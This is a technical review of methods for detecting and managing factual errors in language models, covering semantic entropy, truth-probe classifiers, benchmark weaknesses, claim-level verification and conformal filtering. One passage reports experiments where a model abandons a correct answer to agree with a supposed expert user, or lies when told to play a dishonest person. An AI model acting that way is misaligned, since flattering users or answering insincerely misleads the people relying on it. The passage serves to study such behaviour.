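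3. The program calculates the share p_c of the answers that fall into each group c.
4. It computes the entropy of these shares:

H = −Σ p_c ln p_c

Suppose that ten answers to a question fall into three groups, with seven, two and one answers. Then

H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.250 + 0.322 + 0.230 ≈ 0.80 nats

where a nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. If all ten answers had the same meaning, H would be 0, and if they had ten different meanings, it would be ln 10, or about 2.30. Without the grouping, ten differently worded versions of one right answer would also score 2.30.

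*Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) points out that the result depends on the model that groups the answers. If that model mistakenly puts one of the seven matching answers in its own group, H rises from 0.80 to 1.09. The method also takes a lot of computation because it usually requires five to ten answers per question. Kossen and colleagues therefore trained classifiers in 2024 to estimate semantic entropy from the answering model's internal state during a single answer.

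The test cannot detect a false belief that the model repeats every time, because ten wrong answers with the same meaning have an entropy of 0, just as ten right ones do. Farquhar and colleagues therefore claim only to detect confabulations, the subset of hallucinations in which the answer changes arbitrarily from one try to the next. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) adds the token probabilities of the same sampled answers to the test. This can catch some of the errors that agreement misses, but errors the model makes both consistently and confidently are still hard to identify.

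Orgad and colleagues studied these repeated errors by drawing 30 answers to each TriviaQA question. They trained classifiers to recognise from the model's internal state which kind of question it was answering. The classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90 for questions that produced more than ten different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions where the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time. The internal state is therefore less useful for detecting the errors that repeated sampling misses.

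### Classifiers trained on internal states

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained a small neural network to separate true statements from false ones by the model's internal state at the last token. The statements were simple and covered six topics, such as cities and animals. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, repeated this with Llama 3.1 8B and got an AUROC of at least 0.96 on the original statements. A simpler, linear classifier did about as well. It computes

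P(true) = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the internal state, w and b come from training, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Researchers call w a truth direction, because moving the internal state along it raises the estimated probability that the statement is true.

A classifier can learn to judge whether a model's answer is right from few labelled examples. Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, tested 19 kinds of internal signal on seven sets of questions and five models with 4 to 12 billion weights. The best signals averaged an AUROC of about 0.83, and 128 to 256 labelled answers were enough to reach most of that performance. The classifiers generally did worse when the model was asked for one sentence of reasoning before the answer, and longer reasoning recovered part of the loss. The researchers suggest that a single sentence adds stock phrases without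 adding much information about whether the answer is right.

A classifier can also score well by learning which answers are common. In *Enhancing Fact Retrieval in PLMs through Truthfulness*, Youssef, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024) used a classifier to choose among BERT-base's top answers to LAMA's fill-in-the-blank questions. Accuracy rose from 29.3% to 39.0% when the training facts and the test had a similar mix of answers, but only to 34.2% when every answer was equally common in the training facts. About half of the gain therefore seems to depend on learning which answers are common, although the two training sets may have differed in other ways too.

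### Searching for truth without labels

All these classifiers need someone to label statements as true or false, which is impossible for questions that nobody can answer. Burns and colleagues (2022) proposed a way around this called contrast-consistent search. They turned each yes-or-no question into two statements, one answering "yes" and the other "no". They first removed the average difference between the two kinds of statement, so that the method couldn't simply detect the word "yes". Then they looked for a direction in the internal states that minimises

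[p(yes) + p(no) − 1]² + [min(p(yes), p(no))]²

averaged over the questions, where p is the probability of being true that the direction assigns to a statement. The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The second term is there because giving both statements 0.5 would otherwise be a perfect solution.

The main objection is that properties other than truth also satisfy this formula. Suppose every prompt mentions what a character called Alice thinks the answer is. A direction that gives 1 to the statement Alice agrees with and 0 to the other also brings the formula down to zero, even if Alice is always wrong. A direction that gives 0 to every true statement and 1 to every false one scores just as well as the reverse, so someone who knows a few of the answers has to decide which value means true.

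A theoretical result also supports using labels. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that learning to detect hallucinations from correct examples alone is as hard as identifying a language from sentences in it, a classic problem known to be very difficult. Reliable detection becomes possible when the detector is also trained on wrong examples labelled as wrong. The proof concerns an idealised detector, so it doesn't establish how well a practical one will work.

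### New questions, new wordings and new models

A detector is most useful on questions with no labelled answers. Orgad and colleagues trained classifiers on each of ten sets of questions and tested them on the other nine. Most had an AUROC above 0.5, but they rarely beat the lowest token score in the answer, which needs no training, so the results may not mean that models represent truth in one general way. The classifiers carried over better between tasks that use similar skills, such as recalling facts about films and answering quiz questions. These results are somewhat generous, because the researchers counted an AUROC of 0.3 as 0.7, on the grounds that one could reverse the scores. A user would need labelled answers to know when to reverse them.

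Other studies found smaller losses. *TriLens* (2026) converts the internal state at every layer into token probabilities and measures how spread out they are. It compared this with two earlier detectors on four sets of questions:

| Detector | AUROC on the training set's own kind of question | AUROC on the other three sets |
|---|---|---|
| Azaria and Mitchell's classifier | 0.778 | 0.678 |
| ICR Probe | 0.825 | 0.738 |
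| TriLens | 0.907 | 0.848 |

*DRIFT* (2026) reports scores of mostly 0.72 to 0.88 when a detector for Qwen2.5 7B moved between four datasets. These are more encouraging than Orgad and colleagues' figures, but their ten datasets varied more, from film roles to school mathematics. Srey and colleagues also found that performance clearly dropped on new datasets, especially when the type of task changed. Signals based on raw internal states lost most of their lead there, while simpler summaries, such as how much the state varied between layers, held up better.

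A classifier trained on one model's internal states doesn't transfer directly to another model. *CHORD* (2026) trained three kinds of classifier on one of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Ministral 3 8B and tested them on the others. Performance fell almost to chance, because the same number in an internal state can mean something different in each model. A developer can get around this by running the other model's text through the model the classifier was trained on, as Srey and colleagues did in one experiment.

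Small changes to the wording can also weaken the signal. Haller and colleagues added typos and stray punctuation to true and false statements, translated them into French and Spanish, or changed the word order, as in "Much to learn, you still have." They trained a new classifier on each altered version, so a drop could not be due to a classifier fitting only the original wording. AUROC still fell in nearly every case, generally further the more unusual the text was for the model. Translation lowered it considerably, even though the translated text was no more unusual by their measure. P(True) was less robust than the classifiers on the simple statements. The signals weakened about as quickly on questions that the model answered correctly.

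Negation was an exception. Levinstein and Herrmann found that Azaria and Mitchell's classifier failed on negated versions of its training statements. But when Haller and colleagues trained a classifier on negated statements, it separated true ones from false ones as accurately as with the original statements, so the earlier failure was in the classifier, not in the model's internal state.

Haller and colleagues conclude that the models' knowledge is brittle. That may go too far, since typos can make a sentence harder to read without affecting the stored fact, and a bad translation may no longer be clearly true or false. They could test this by having the model restore the original sentence before the classifier reads its internal state. If the signal returned, that would show the model had stored the fact all along.

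### Comparisons on recent models

For *reasoning* models, the best evidence covers signals that need no training. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-30B-A3B and an 8-billion-weight model trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*. They used 17 sets of questions, mostly multiple choice. Agreement is the share of samples that give the most common answer. Stated confidence is the average confidence the model reports in the samples that give that answer. The combined score is the mean of the two. For example, if seven of ten samples agree and the average confidence of those seven is 0.9, the combined score is 0.8.

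| Signal | Samples | Mathematics | Science and engineering | Humanities and other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Agreement | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Combined | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Combined | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

Combining stated confidence with agreement across two samples beat using either signal alone with eight. This matters for reasoning models because each extra sample requires another long piece of reasoning. The results were weakest in law and history, which depend more on stored facts. Stated confidence from one sample reached only 0.574 in law and 0.636 in history, while the combined score with eight samples reached 0.681 and 0.716. Agreement may work better on open questions, where two wrong guesses are less likely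 to match than on multiple-choice questions.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), a smaller test of GPT-4.1-mini on 50 difficult science questions, also found no clearly best measure. Agreement correlated most strongly with being right (0.31), ahead of stated confidence (0.21) and P(True) (0.19), but stated confidence was better for choosing which answers to keep. With so few questions, all these differences could be due to chance.

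Classifiers have looked much better in some comparisons, partly because the tests were too easy. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) compared 22 detectors and found that four of six popular test sets put both the right answer and a false one in the prompt. On one of these, HaluEval, a program that only compared the words of the two answers scored 0.98. Their own classifier scored 0.96 on HaluEval, but only 0.62 when the model had to write the answers itself. The TriLens comparison also used HaluEval as one of its four test sets, so some of its scores may be inflated.

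Hussain and Kantarcioglu then tested 12 models with up to 72 billion weights on two further sets. On TruthfulQA, Azaria and Mitchell's classifier averaged 0.706 and SelfCheckGPT 0.539. On HaluBench, which covers several subjects, the averages were 0.879 and 0.557. The classifier also outscored SelfCheckGPT on the two models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. On the larger of these, with 70 billion weights, the classifier scored 0.729 on TruthfulQA and 0.865 on HaluBench, while SelfCheckGPT scored 0.533 and 0.635.

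These results favour classifiers over agreement, but they are weaker evidence about catching a model's own inventions. HaluBench had 250 right and 250 wrong answers for every model, so the models were apparently reading text that others had written. Comparing the words alone also scored 0.77 on HaluBench. On RAGTruth, which tests whether answers are faithful to supplied documents, the classifier did no better than chance.

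In a test closer to ordinary use, Srey and colleagues had three models write about people, books, films and other subjects, then checked each claim separately. They compared classifiers trained only on short questions with semantic entropy and other signals that need no training. Neither approach was consistently better. The classifiers were among the best methods for Qwen3 8B, but for Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B the other signals were often as good or better. Several combinations of signal and subject performed close to chance. The classifiers had the advantage of needing one response instead of five.

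None of these studies tested a classifier on the internal states of the strongest closed models, which only their developers can read. For those models, outside researchers mostly have to rely on stated confidence and agreement.

### What a model treats as true

Even a perfect reading of what a model treats as true would miss some falsehoods. For example, the answer "Tokyo" to the question of which city last hosted the Summer Olympics became false after the Paris Games. A model trained before then would still produce the same probabilities, samples and internal states for the same prompt, so a detector that uses only these could not detect the change. Popular misconceptions cause a similar problem, because a model may have learned the false version as thoroughly as any fact.

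Kadavath and colleagues point out that P(True) is about accepted truth, while P(IK) is about the model itself. Labels can hide this distinction, because a classifier trained on statements that people have labelled true or false learns whatever separates the two groups. For familiar facts, that could be truth, the model's agreement or just how common a statement is. The classifier could also be detecting the features for familiar names that researchers found in Gemma and Claude, and a model can recognise a name without having the right fact about it.

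Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tried to separate some of these meanings in Llama 3.3 70B. They trained linear classifiers on five kinds of truth, including facts about the world, logical inferences and facts within fiction, such as who carried the One Ring. The classifiers scored above 0.95 on their own kind and carried over well to the other four. They did much worse, at about 0.55, in two situations where the model had a reason to depart from the truth:

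- The model first answered a science or mathematics question normally. The researchers then asked it again, adding that the user was an expert who believed a different answer, and collected the cases where the model switched to that answer.
- The prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. A true statement then counted as the lie, because it broke the instruction.

A classifier trained on all the situations together did well on all of them, so the internal states did contain the information. Ying and colleagues conclude that models have several truth directions, some general and some specific to one situation. But the labels in the first of these two tests mark whether the model abandoned its earlier answer, which may have been wrong, and the second test reverses the usual labels. Since neither set of labels marks truth, low scores on these tests are better evidence that classifiers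 can miss insincere answers than that they miss false ones.

Another kind of classifier identifies where an answer came from. Brink and colleagues trained one on cases where a model had to recall a name from its weights and cases where it could read the name in the prompt. It separated the two with an F1 of up to 0.96, while classifiers given only the words of the passages reached about 0.65 to 0.67. Such a classifier can reveal when a chatbot has answered from its weights instead of the policy document in its prompt. Error rates rose by up to 70% when the model used the wrong source. Its answer could still be wrong when it used the right one, because what a model recalls from its weights can be false.

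## When is generated knowledge good enough to use?

No detector catches every false statement, so anyone who uses generated knowledge accepts some risk of error. How much risk is acceptable depends on the use. Medical advice calls for a lower risk than a chat about films, because a wrong dose can kill a patient while a wrong name does little harm.

### A rule for deciding

Let p be the chance that a statement is right, B the benefit of using it if it is right, H the harm of using it if it is wrong, and C the cost of checking it. If the check never makes a mistake, the average value of each option is:

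- use the statement unchecked: pB − (1 − p)H
- check it and use it only if it is right: pB − C
- leave it out: 0

Using the statement unchecked is better than leaving it out when

p > H / (B + H)

This is the same threshold as in the reward schemes that teach models to abstain, with λ = H/B. Checking is better than using the statement unchecked when the harm it prevents on average, (1 − p)H, is greater than the effort it takes, C. It is better than leaving the statement out when pB > C.

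Suppose someone wants a director's name to find a film in a catalogue, and someone else wants the dose of a medicine. All values are in minutes of the user's time, and the harm of a wrong dose is an invented figure of 10,000 minutes:

| | Film director | Medicine dose |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being right (p) | 80% | 99% |
| Benefit if right (B) | 5 | 5 |
| Harm if wrong (H) | 2 | 10,000 |
| Cost of checking (C) | 3 | 3 |
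| Average value, unchecked | 3.6 | −95.05 |
| Average value, checked | 1.0 | 1.95 |

The user can accept the director's name without checking it, even though the model is wrong one time in five. The dose needs checking unless the model is right more than 99.97% of the time. If only half of the model's answers about doses were right, checking them would take more time than it saved (2.5 − 3 = −0.5), and the user should go straight to the leaflet.

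The chance p has to come from similar questions, because a model's overall accuracy can be misleading. BMJ's *Substantial amount of medical information provided by popular chatbots inaccurate and incomplete* (2026) reports a study of five chatbots in which half the answers to health questions were "somewhat" or "highly" problematic. An answer could be problematic because it was incomplete, so not all of these were necessarily false. AIhub's *Half of AI health answers are wrong even though they sound convincing* (2026) reports that reviewers in the same study rated 32% of the answers to open-ended questions as highly problematic, but only 7% of those to closed ones. About a quarter of the answers on vaccines and cancer were problematic to some degree, and the chatbots did worst on nutrition and athletic performance.

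### When a false statement spoils the result

The harm H depends on how the statement is used. In the dialogue system by Li and colleagues, generated text only helped to choose among retrieved passages, so a false statement couldn't enter the reply directly. A false statement can do more damage when a model answers from generated text, but it doesn't always.

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Factuality*, compared generated and retrieved text on 500 examples from Natural Questions and 500 from the Wizard of Wikipedia conversations. Three language models wrote background text, and a retriever called DPR found passages in Wikipedia. A model then answered from each text. The researchers scored the texts automatically on four qualities:

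- factuality, meaning whether outside evidence supports the text
- relevance to the question
- coherence
- informativeness, meaning how unexpected the text is to an older model, GPT-2

They also measured two effects on the final task. Helpfulness is how much better the text predicts the right answer than random text does, and validity is whether the final answer is factually right. These are the results when the models wrote their texts without seeing any examples first:

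| Source of the text | Factual text, questions | Valid answers, questions | Factual text, conversations | Valid answers, conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR (retrieved) | 97.8% | 36.9% | 92.0% | 61.5% |
| FLAN-T5 | 58.4% | 32.5% | 77.9% | 57.0% |
| LLaMA | 94.2% | 42.0% | 89.5% | 63.5% |
| ChatGPT | 83.6% | 43.4% | 88.5% | 59.8% |

On the questions, text from LLaMA and ChatGPT led to more valid answers than the retrieved passages, even though more of it was false. In the conversations, only LLaMA's text outperformed the passages in this way. DPR's high factuality scores are less impressive than they look because its passages came from Wikipedia, which was also the researchers' main source of evidence.

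*Beyond Factuality* found that factuality was the only quality of generated text with a statistically significant link to valid answers. On a scale from −1 to 1, its correlation with valid answers was 0.15 for the questions and 0.24 for the conversations, while relevance had correlations of −0.02 and 0.09. These results for generated text don't support the abstract's conclusion that lower factuality doesn't significantly hinder the final task and that relevance and coherence matter more than small factual mistakes.

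For retrieved passages on the questions, relevance did matter more than factuality (0.19 versus 0.04). Nearly all of those passages were factual, so factuality could hardly explain why some led to better answers than others.

All these correlations are weak. As with false facts in reasoning traces, the question's obscurity may cause both the false text and the wrong answer.

The paper's examples suggest that the effect of an error depends on which fact is wrong. When the question was who wrote the song "The Glory of Love", LLaMA generated the correct name, Billy Hill, but made a mistake in less important details, and the final answer was still right. FLAN-T5 generated the wrong name, Irving Berlin, and the final answer repeated the error. For a question about rain with a high concentration of acids, DPR retrieved an irrelevant passage about ice pellets, and the final answer was wrong ("icy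 rain").

Chen and colleagues also found that LLaMA's error rate rose with the length of its text, so it is safer to ask only for the facts the task needs. Generating five texts and picking the best by a mix of the four qualities raised ChatGPT's helpfulness score from 0.146 to 0.209, but raised the share of valid answers by less than one percentage point.

### When to look something up instead

A user can also ignore the model's memory and have it answer from retrieved text. If such answers are right with probability q, and retrieval costs C, it is worth doing when

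(q − p)(B + H) > C

In the film example, retrieval would have to be about 43 percentage points more accurate than the model's memory. For the medicine, an advantage of 0.03 percentage points would be enough. If q is lower than p, retrieval does harm even when it is free.

*When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) found cases of both kinds. The researchers built PopQA, about 14,000 questions made from 16 types of Wikidata facts, and measured each subject's popularity by the monthly views of its Wikipedia page. They tested ten models without fine-tuning. GPT-3 got 35% of all the questions right, but only 19% of the 4,000 about the least popular subjects. GPT-Neo, with 20 billion weights, got 16% of those right, so the much larger GPT-3 had little advantage on obscure subjects.

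The researchers then put one retrieved Wikipedia paragraph before each question. With the better of two retrievers, GPT-3's accuracy rose by 7 points. A GPT-Neo model with only 2.7 billion weights did better with retrieval than GPT-3 without it. But retrieval could make large models less accurate on questions about popular subjects, because they could already answer these questions and the paragraph was sometimes misleading. Having the model write its own documents, as in GenRead, helped GPT-3 considerably but did little for the smaller models.

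Adaptive Retrieval uses retrieval only when a subject's popularity is below a threshold. It improved results on PopQA by up to 10% and halved the cost of using GPT-3.

Later findings change where the threshold should be and what it should be based on. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning helps strong models recall many less popular facts, so it may be worth letting such a model reason before running a search. Popularity is also too coarse a measure. A famous bridge's page views are the same whether a question asks for its name or its opening year, but Li found that models know the opening year less often. Estimating confidence in each answer, for example by checking whether repeated samples agree, would avoid this problem, though it misses errors that the model repeats.

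Retrieval is also far from perfect, as the many unsupported claims in HalluHard's web-search results show.

### Checking a text claim by claim

A long text is much less likely to be entirely right than any one statement in it. If a text makes 20 independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. So it makes sense to judge each claim separately.

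FActScore, a method from 2023, breaks a text such as a biography into short claims that each contain one piece of information. It then looks for support for each claim in a source such as Wikipedia:

factual precision = supported claims / all claims

SAFE, from 2024, does this with a language model and Google. The model splits the text into claims, rewrites each one to make sense on its own, searches for evidence and judges whether the results support it. Researchers developed both methods to grade models, but a user can follow the same steps to remove unsupported claims before using the text. HalluHard, which is more recent, uses a stricter version that checks the model's own citations.

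Checking a text claim by claim has limits. A true claim may be missing from the source, and a text can mislead through what it omits even if every claim is true. A high precision score also doesn't mean the text is useful, because a model can get one by stating a few obvious facts.

Chain-of-Verification, which Dhuliawala and colleagues proposed in 2023, has a model question its own text without necessarily using outside evidence:

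1. The model writes a draft.
2. It writes questions that would test the facts in the draft, such as "When did the museum open?"
3. It answers these questions separately. In the stricter versions it can't see the draft, so it can't simply copy a mistake from it.
4. It compares the answers with the draft and writes a corrected version.

Self-questioning can catch an error that arose only from how the model was writing the draft, such as a wrong date, but not one that the model repeats in every context. It is therefore a poor substitute for an outside check when errors would have serious consequences.

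The decision rule also applies to single claims. In a leaflet about a medicine, someone might check every dose and interaction but not the year the drug was discovered.

### Dropping claims until a target error rate is met

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, developed a way to filter claims that comes with a statistical guarantee. The user chooses a tolerable error rate α, such as 10%. The method then removes the least certain claims so that everything left in an answer is right with a probability of at least 1 − α. It first needs n calibration questions with checked answers:

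1. The model answers each calibration question. A program splits the answers into claims and gives each claim a confidence score.
2. For each answer, the program records r, the score of the most confident false claim. Dropping every claim with a score of r or less would leave only true ones.
3. It sorts the n values of r from lowest to highest and takes the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the cut-off.
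4. For each new answer, it drops every claim that scores no higher than the cut-off.

Suppose a calibration answer has three true claims, with scores of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60, and one false claim, with a score of 0.70. The answer's r is 0.70, and removing the false claim also removes the true claim at 0.60.

With 99 calibration questions and α = 10%, the cut-off is the 90th value of r. If a new question comes from the same source, its own r is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the ranking. There is therefore a 90% chance that it is no higher than the cut-off, in which case the filter removes every false claim. In general, if no two values of r are equal,

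1 − α ≤ P(everything left is right) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

The upper limit also requires that a stricter cut-off never turns a correct answer into an incorrect one. In the example, the probability is between 90% and 91%.

Mohri and Hashimoto used GPT-4 to write the answers and find the least certain claims in them. Removing those claims raised the share of answers that were entirely right from 30% to 80% on FActScore's questions, from 78% to 93% on Natural Questions and from 75% to 95% on mathematics problems. The filtered answers still contained most of the original claims.

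The lower limit holds however poor the confidence scores are, but with worse scores the program has to delete more claims. In the extreme case it returns an empty answer, which counts as correct because it contains no false claims, so the guarantee doesn't ensure that an answer is useful.

The guarantee holds only if the calibration questions and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that their order makes no difference to the probabilities. This condition fails if users start asking about other subjects, or if the developer changes the model after calibration. The guarantee also depends on how the calibration answers are judged. If an automatic judge accepts false claims, the 90% refers to the judge's verdicts, not to the truth.

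Even when the guarantee holds, it applies only to the average over all questions. Suppose 80% of questions are about famous people and 20% are about obscure people, and the filtered answers are right 97.5% of the time for famous people but only 60% of the time for obscure ones. The average is 0.8 × 97.5% + 0.2 × 60% = 90%, which meets the target, but a user who asks only about obscure people gets a wrong answer 40% of the time.

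The decision rule can help set α. If B is the benefit of a fully correct answer and H the harm of one with an error, using the answer unchecked is worthwhile when the error rate is below B/(B + H). For the medicine, this threshold is 5/10,005, or about 0.05%. Because α can't be smaller than 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of checked answers, calibration would require at least 2,000 of them. When errors are very harmful, it may be easier to check every answer.

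### A hundred million statements from one model

GPTKB, a series of knowledge bases that language models wrote, shows how the decision changes at large scale. *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (2025) describes how researchers built the first one with GPT-4o-mini. They started with the American engineer Vannevar Bush, kept asking about each new name in the answers, and stopped ten steps away from him. The process took 27 hours, cost $3,500, and produced 101 million triples about 2.9 million subjects.

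In *GPTKB v1.5*, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) built the second collection, which Ghosh and colleagues audited. At the estimated 75% accuracy, about 25 million of its 100 million statements are inaccurate. For GPTKB 2.0, 94.5% of a sample of 200 triples were rated true. If the sample was random, probably between 3% and 10% of the collection's 38.4 million triples, or about 1.2 to 3.7 million, would not be rated true.

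A triple in GPTKB 1.5 cost about a hundredth of a cent to generate, so nearly all the expense of building a reliable collection would come from checking. At one minute per triple, checking GPTKB 2.0 would take 640,000 hours, or about 320 years of full-time work. Checking each triple only when someone needs it would take far less work.

Errors also compound when a query combines several triples, such as a query for the birthplace of the founder of the company that made a product. If errors are independent, all three triples in that chain are correct 42% of the time at 75% accuracy per triple, and 84% of the time at 94.5%. A collection accurate enough for single facts may therefore be too unreliable for longer queries.

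The same collection can still be usable for exploring a model's strengths and weaknesses, which is partly why Hu and colleagues offer version 1.5. A false triple then shows something about the model, and it does no harm as long as nobody takes it for a fact about the world. But a missing triple doesn't prove that the model lacks the fact. *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (2024), which introduced the method, notes that better prompts might draw out more.

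### Why readers are a weak check

The calculations so far assume that a check catches every false statement. If it catches only a share d of them, it prevents an average harm of d(1 − p)H instead of (1 − p)H. When the only check is a person reading the answer, d may be small.

The way a chatbot answers can make people less careful. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a study by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar. The more conversational a chatbot was, the less its users kept their usual doubts about machines, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong". The researchers found that verification tools can help users become more sceptical. However, these tools only help users who already suspect an error or have formed a habit of checking.

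A model's false answer can also replace a right one that a person would have given alone. In an experiment reported in The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, participants could consult a model that was usually wrong on the questions. Their accuracy was 9%, compared with 27% for people without AI. Only 3% were willing to admit they didn't know, compared with 44% without AI. When the researchers paid for good answers, accuracy rose to 16% and willingness to admit not knowing rose to 8%, both still far below the figures for people working alone.

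The researchers deliberately chose a bad model so that following its advice couldn't be a sensible choice. We therefore can't use the drop in accuracy to estimate the effect of a model that is usually right, which could well make people more accurate overall. But the experiment shows that people may fail to notice when a model is unreliable.

The Next Web also mentions research from the Wharton business school in which people accepted wrong AI answers 80% of the time. If readers of the medicine answer did the same, d would be 0.2, and the average harm of using the answer would fall only from 100 minutes to 80. That is still far more than the benefit of about 5 minutes, so reading the answer carefully is no substitute for checking the leaflet.

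### Models that hold few facts

A developer can also try to keep a model from answering from memory. Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, replaced the names of people, places and other entities in the pretraining text with tags such as "PERSON184". Each name kept the same tag throughout a document, so the model could follow the text without linking facts to a real name. When the model answers a question, a program replaces the names in the question and any supplied documents with tags, then puts the real names back in the answer.

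They trained pairs of models that differed only in whether the text contained names, and fine-tuned both on each task. The table shows results for a pair with 1.7 billion weights and 10 billion tokens of pretraining text:

| Test | Ordinary model | Knowledgeless model |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA facts, no documents | 27.3% | 2.1% |
| Natural Questions, retrieved passages | 35.7 | 44.9 |
| TriviaQA, retrieved passages | 52.8 | 63.4 |
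| FEVER (checking claims), retrieved passages | 79.6 | 84.2 |
| Abstentions on Natural Questions, retrieved passages | 11% | 19% |

In terms of the decision rule, the design gives up almost all of p to raise q. The relative gain was 26% on Natural Questions and 20% on TriviaQA, but only 6% on FEVER. The knowledgeless model also kept more of its accuracy when retrieval missed the right passage, scoring 62.7 against 54.3.

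In another test, the models decided whether to search. On Natural Questions, the knowledgeless model searched 56% of the time and the ordinary one 41%. The knowledgeless model's rate of unsupported answers was 13.2, compared with 21.5 for the ordinary one. Its score of 61.7 on TriviaQA is puzzling, because it searched for only 49% of the questions. A model with almost no stored facts should get very few of the questions it didn't search for right, so either the score leaves out questions it declined to answer, or it answered some from knowledge that the closed-book tests didn't detect.

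The largest models in these experiments had 3 billion weights, and none was trained on more than 20 billion tokens, while current open-weight models are trained on trillions. It is unclear whether the advantage would hold at that scale, or whether a large model could do without names and still be good at everything else people want from it. The design suits a system that always has reliable documents, such as an assistant for a company's internal rules, but it is a bad choice for a user who has no documents or search and needs the model's own knowledge.

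Removing names doesn't remove all facts, either. The program missed an estimated 10% to 13% of the names, and Cohen and colleagues kept numbers and dates so that the text would still make sense. A model could therefore learn from other airlines' websites that passengers may claim a bereavement fare within 90 days, and state this as the policy of an airline that has no such rule.
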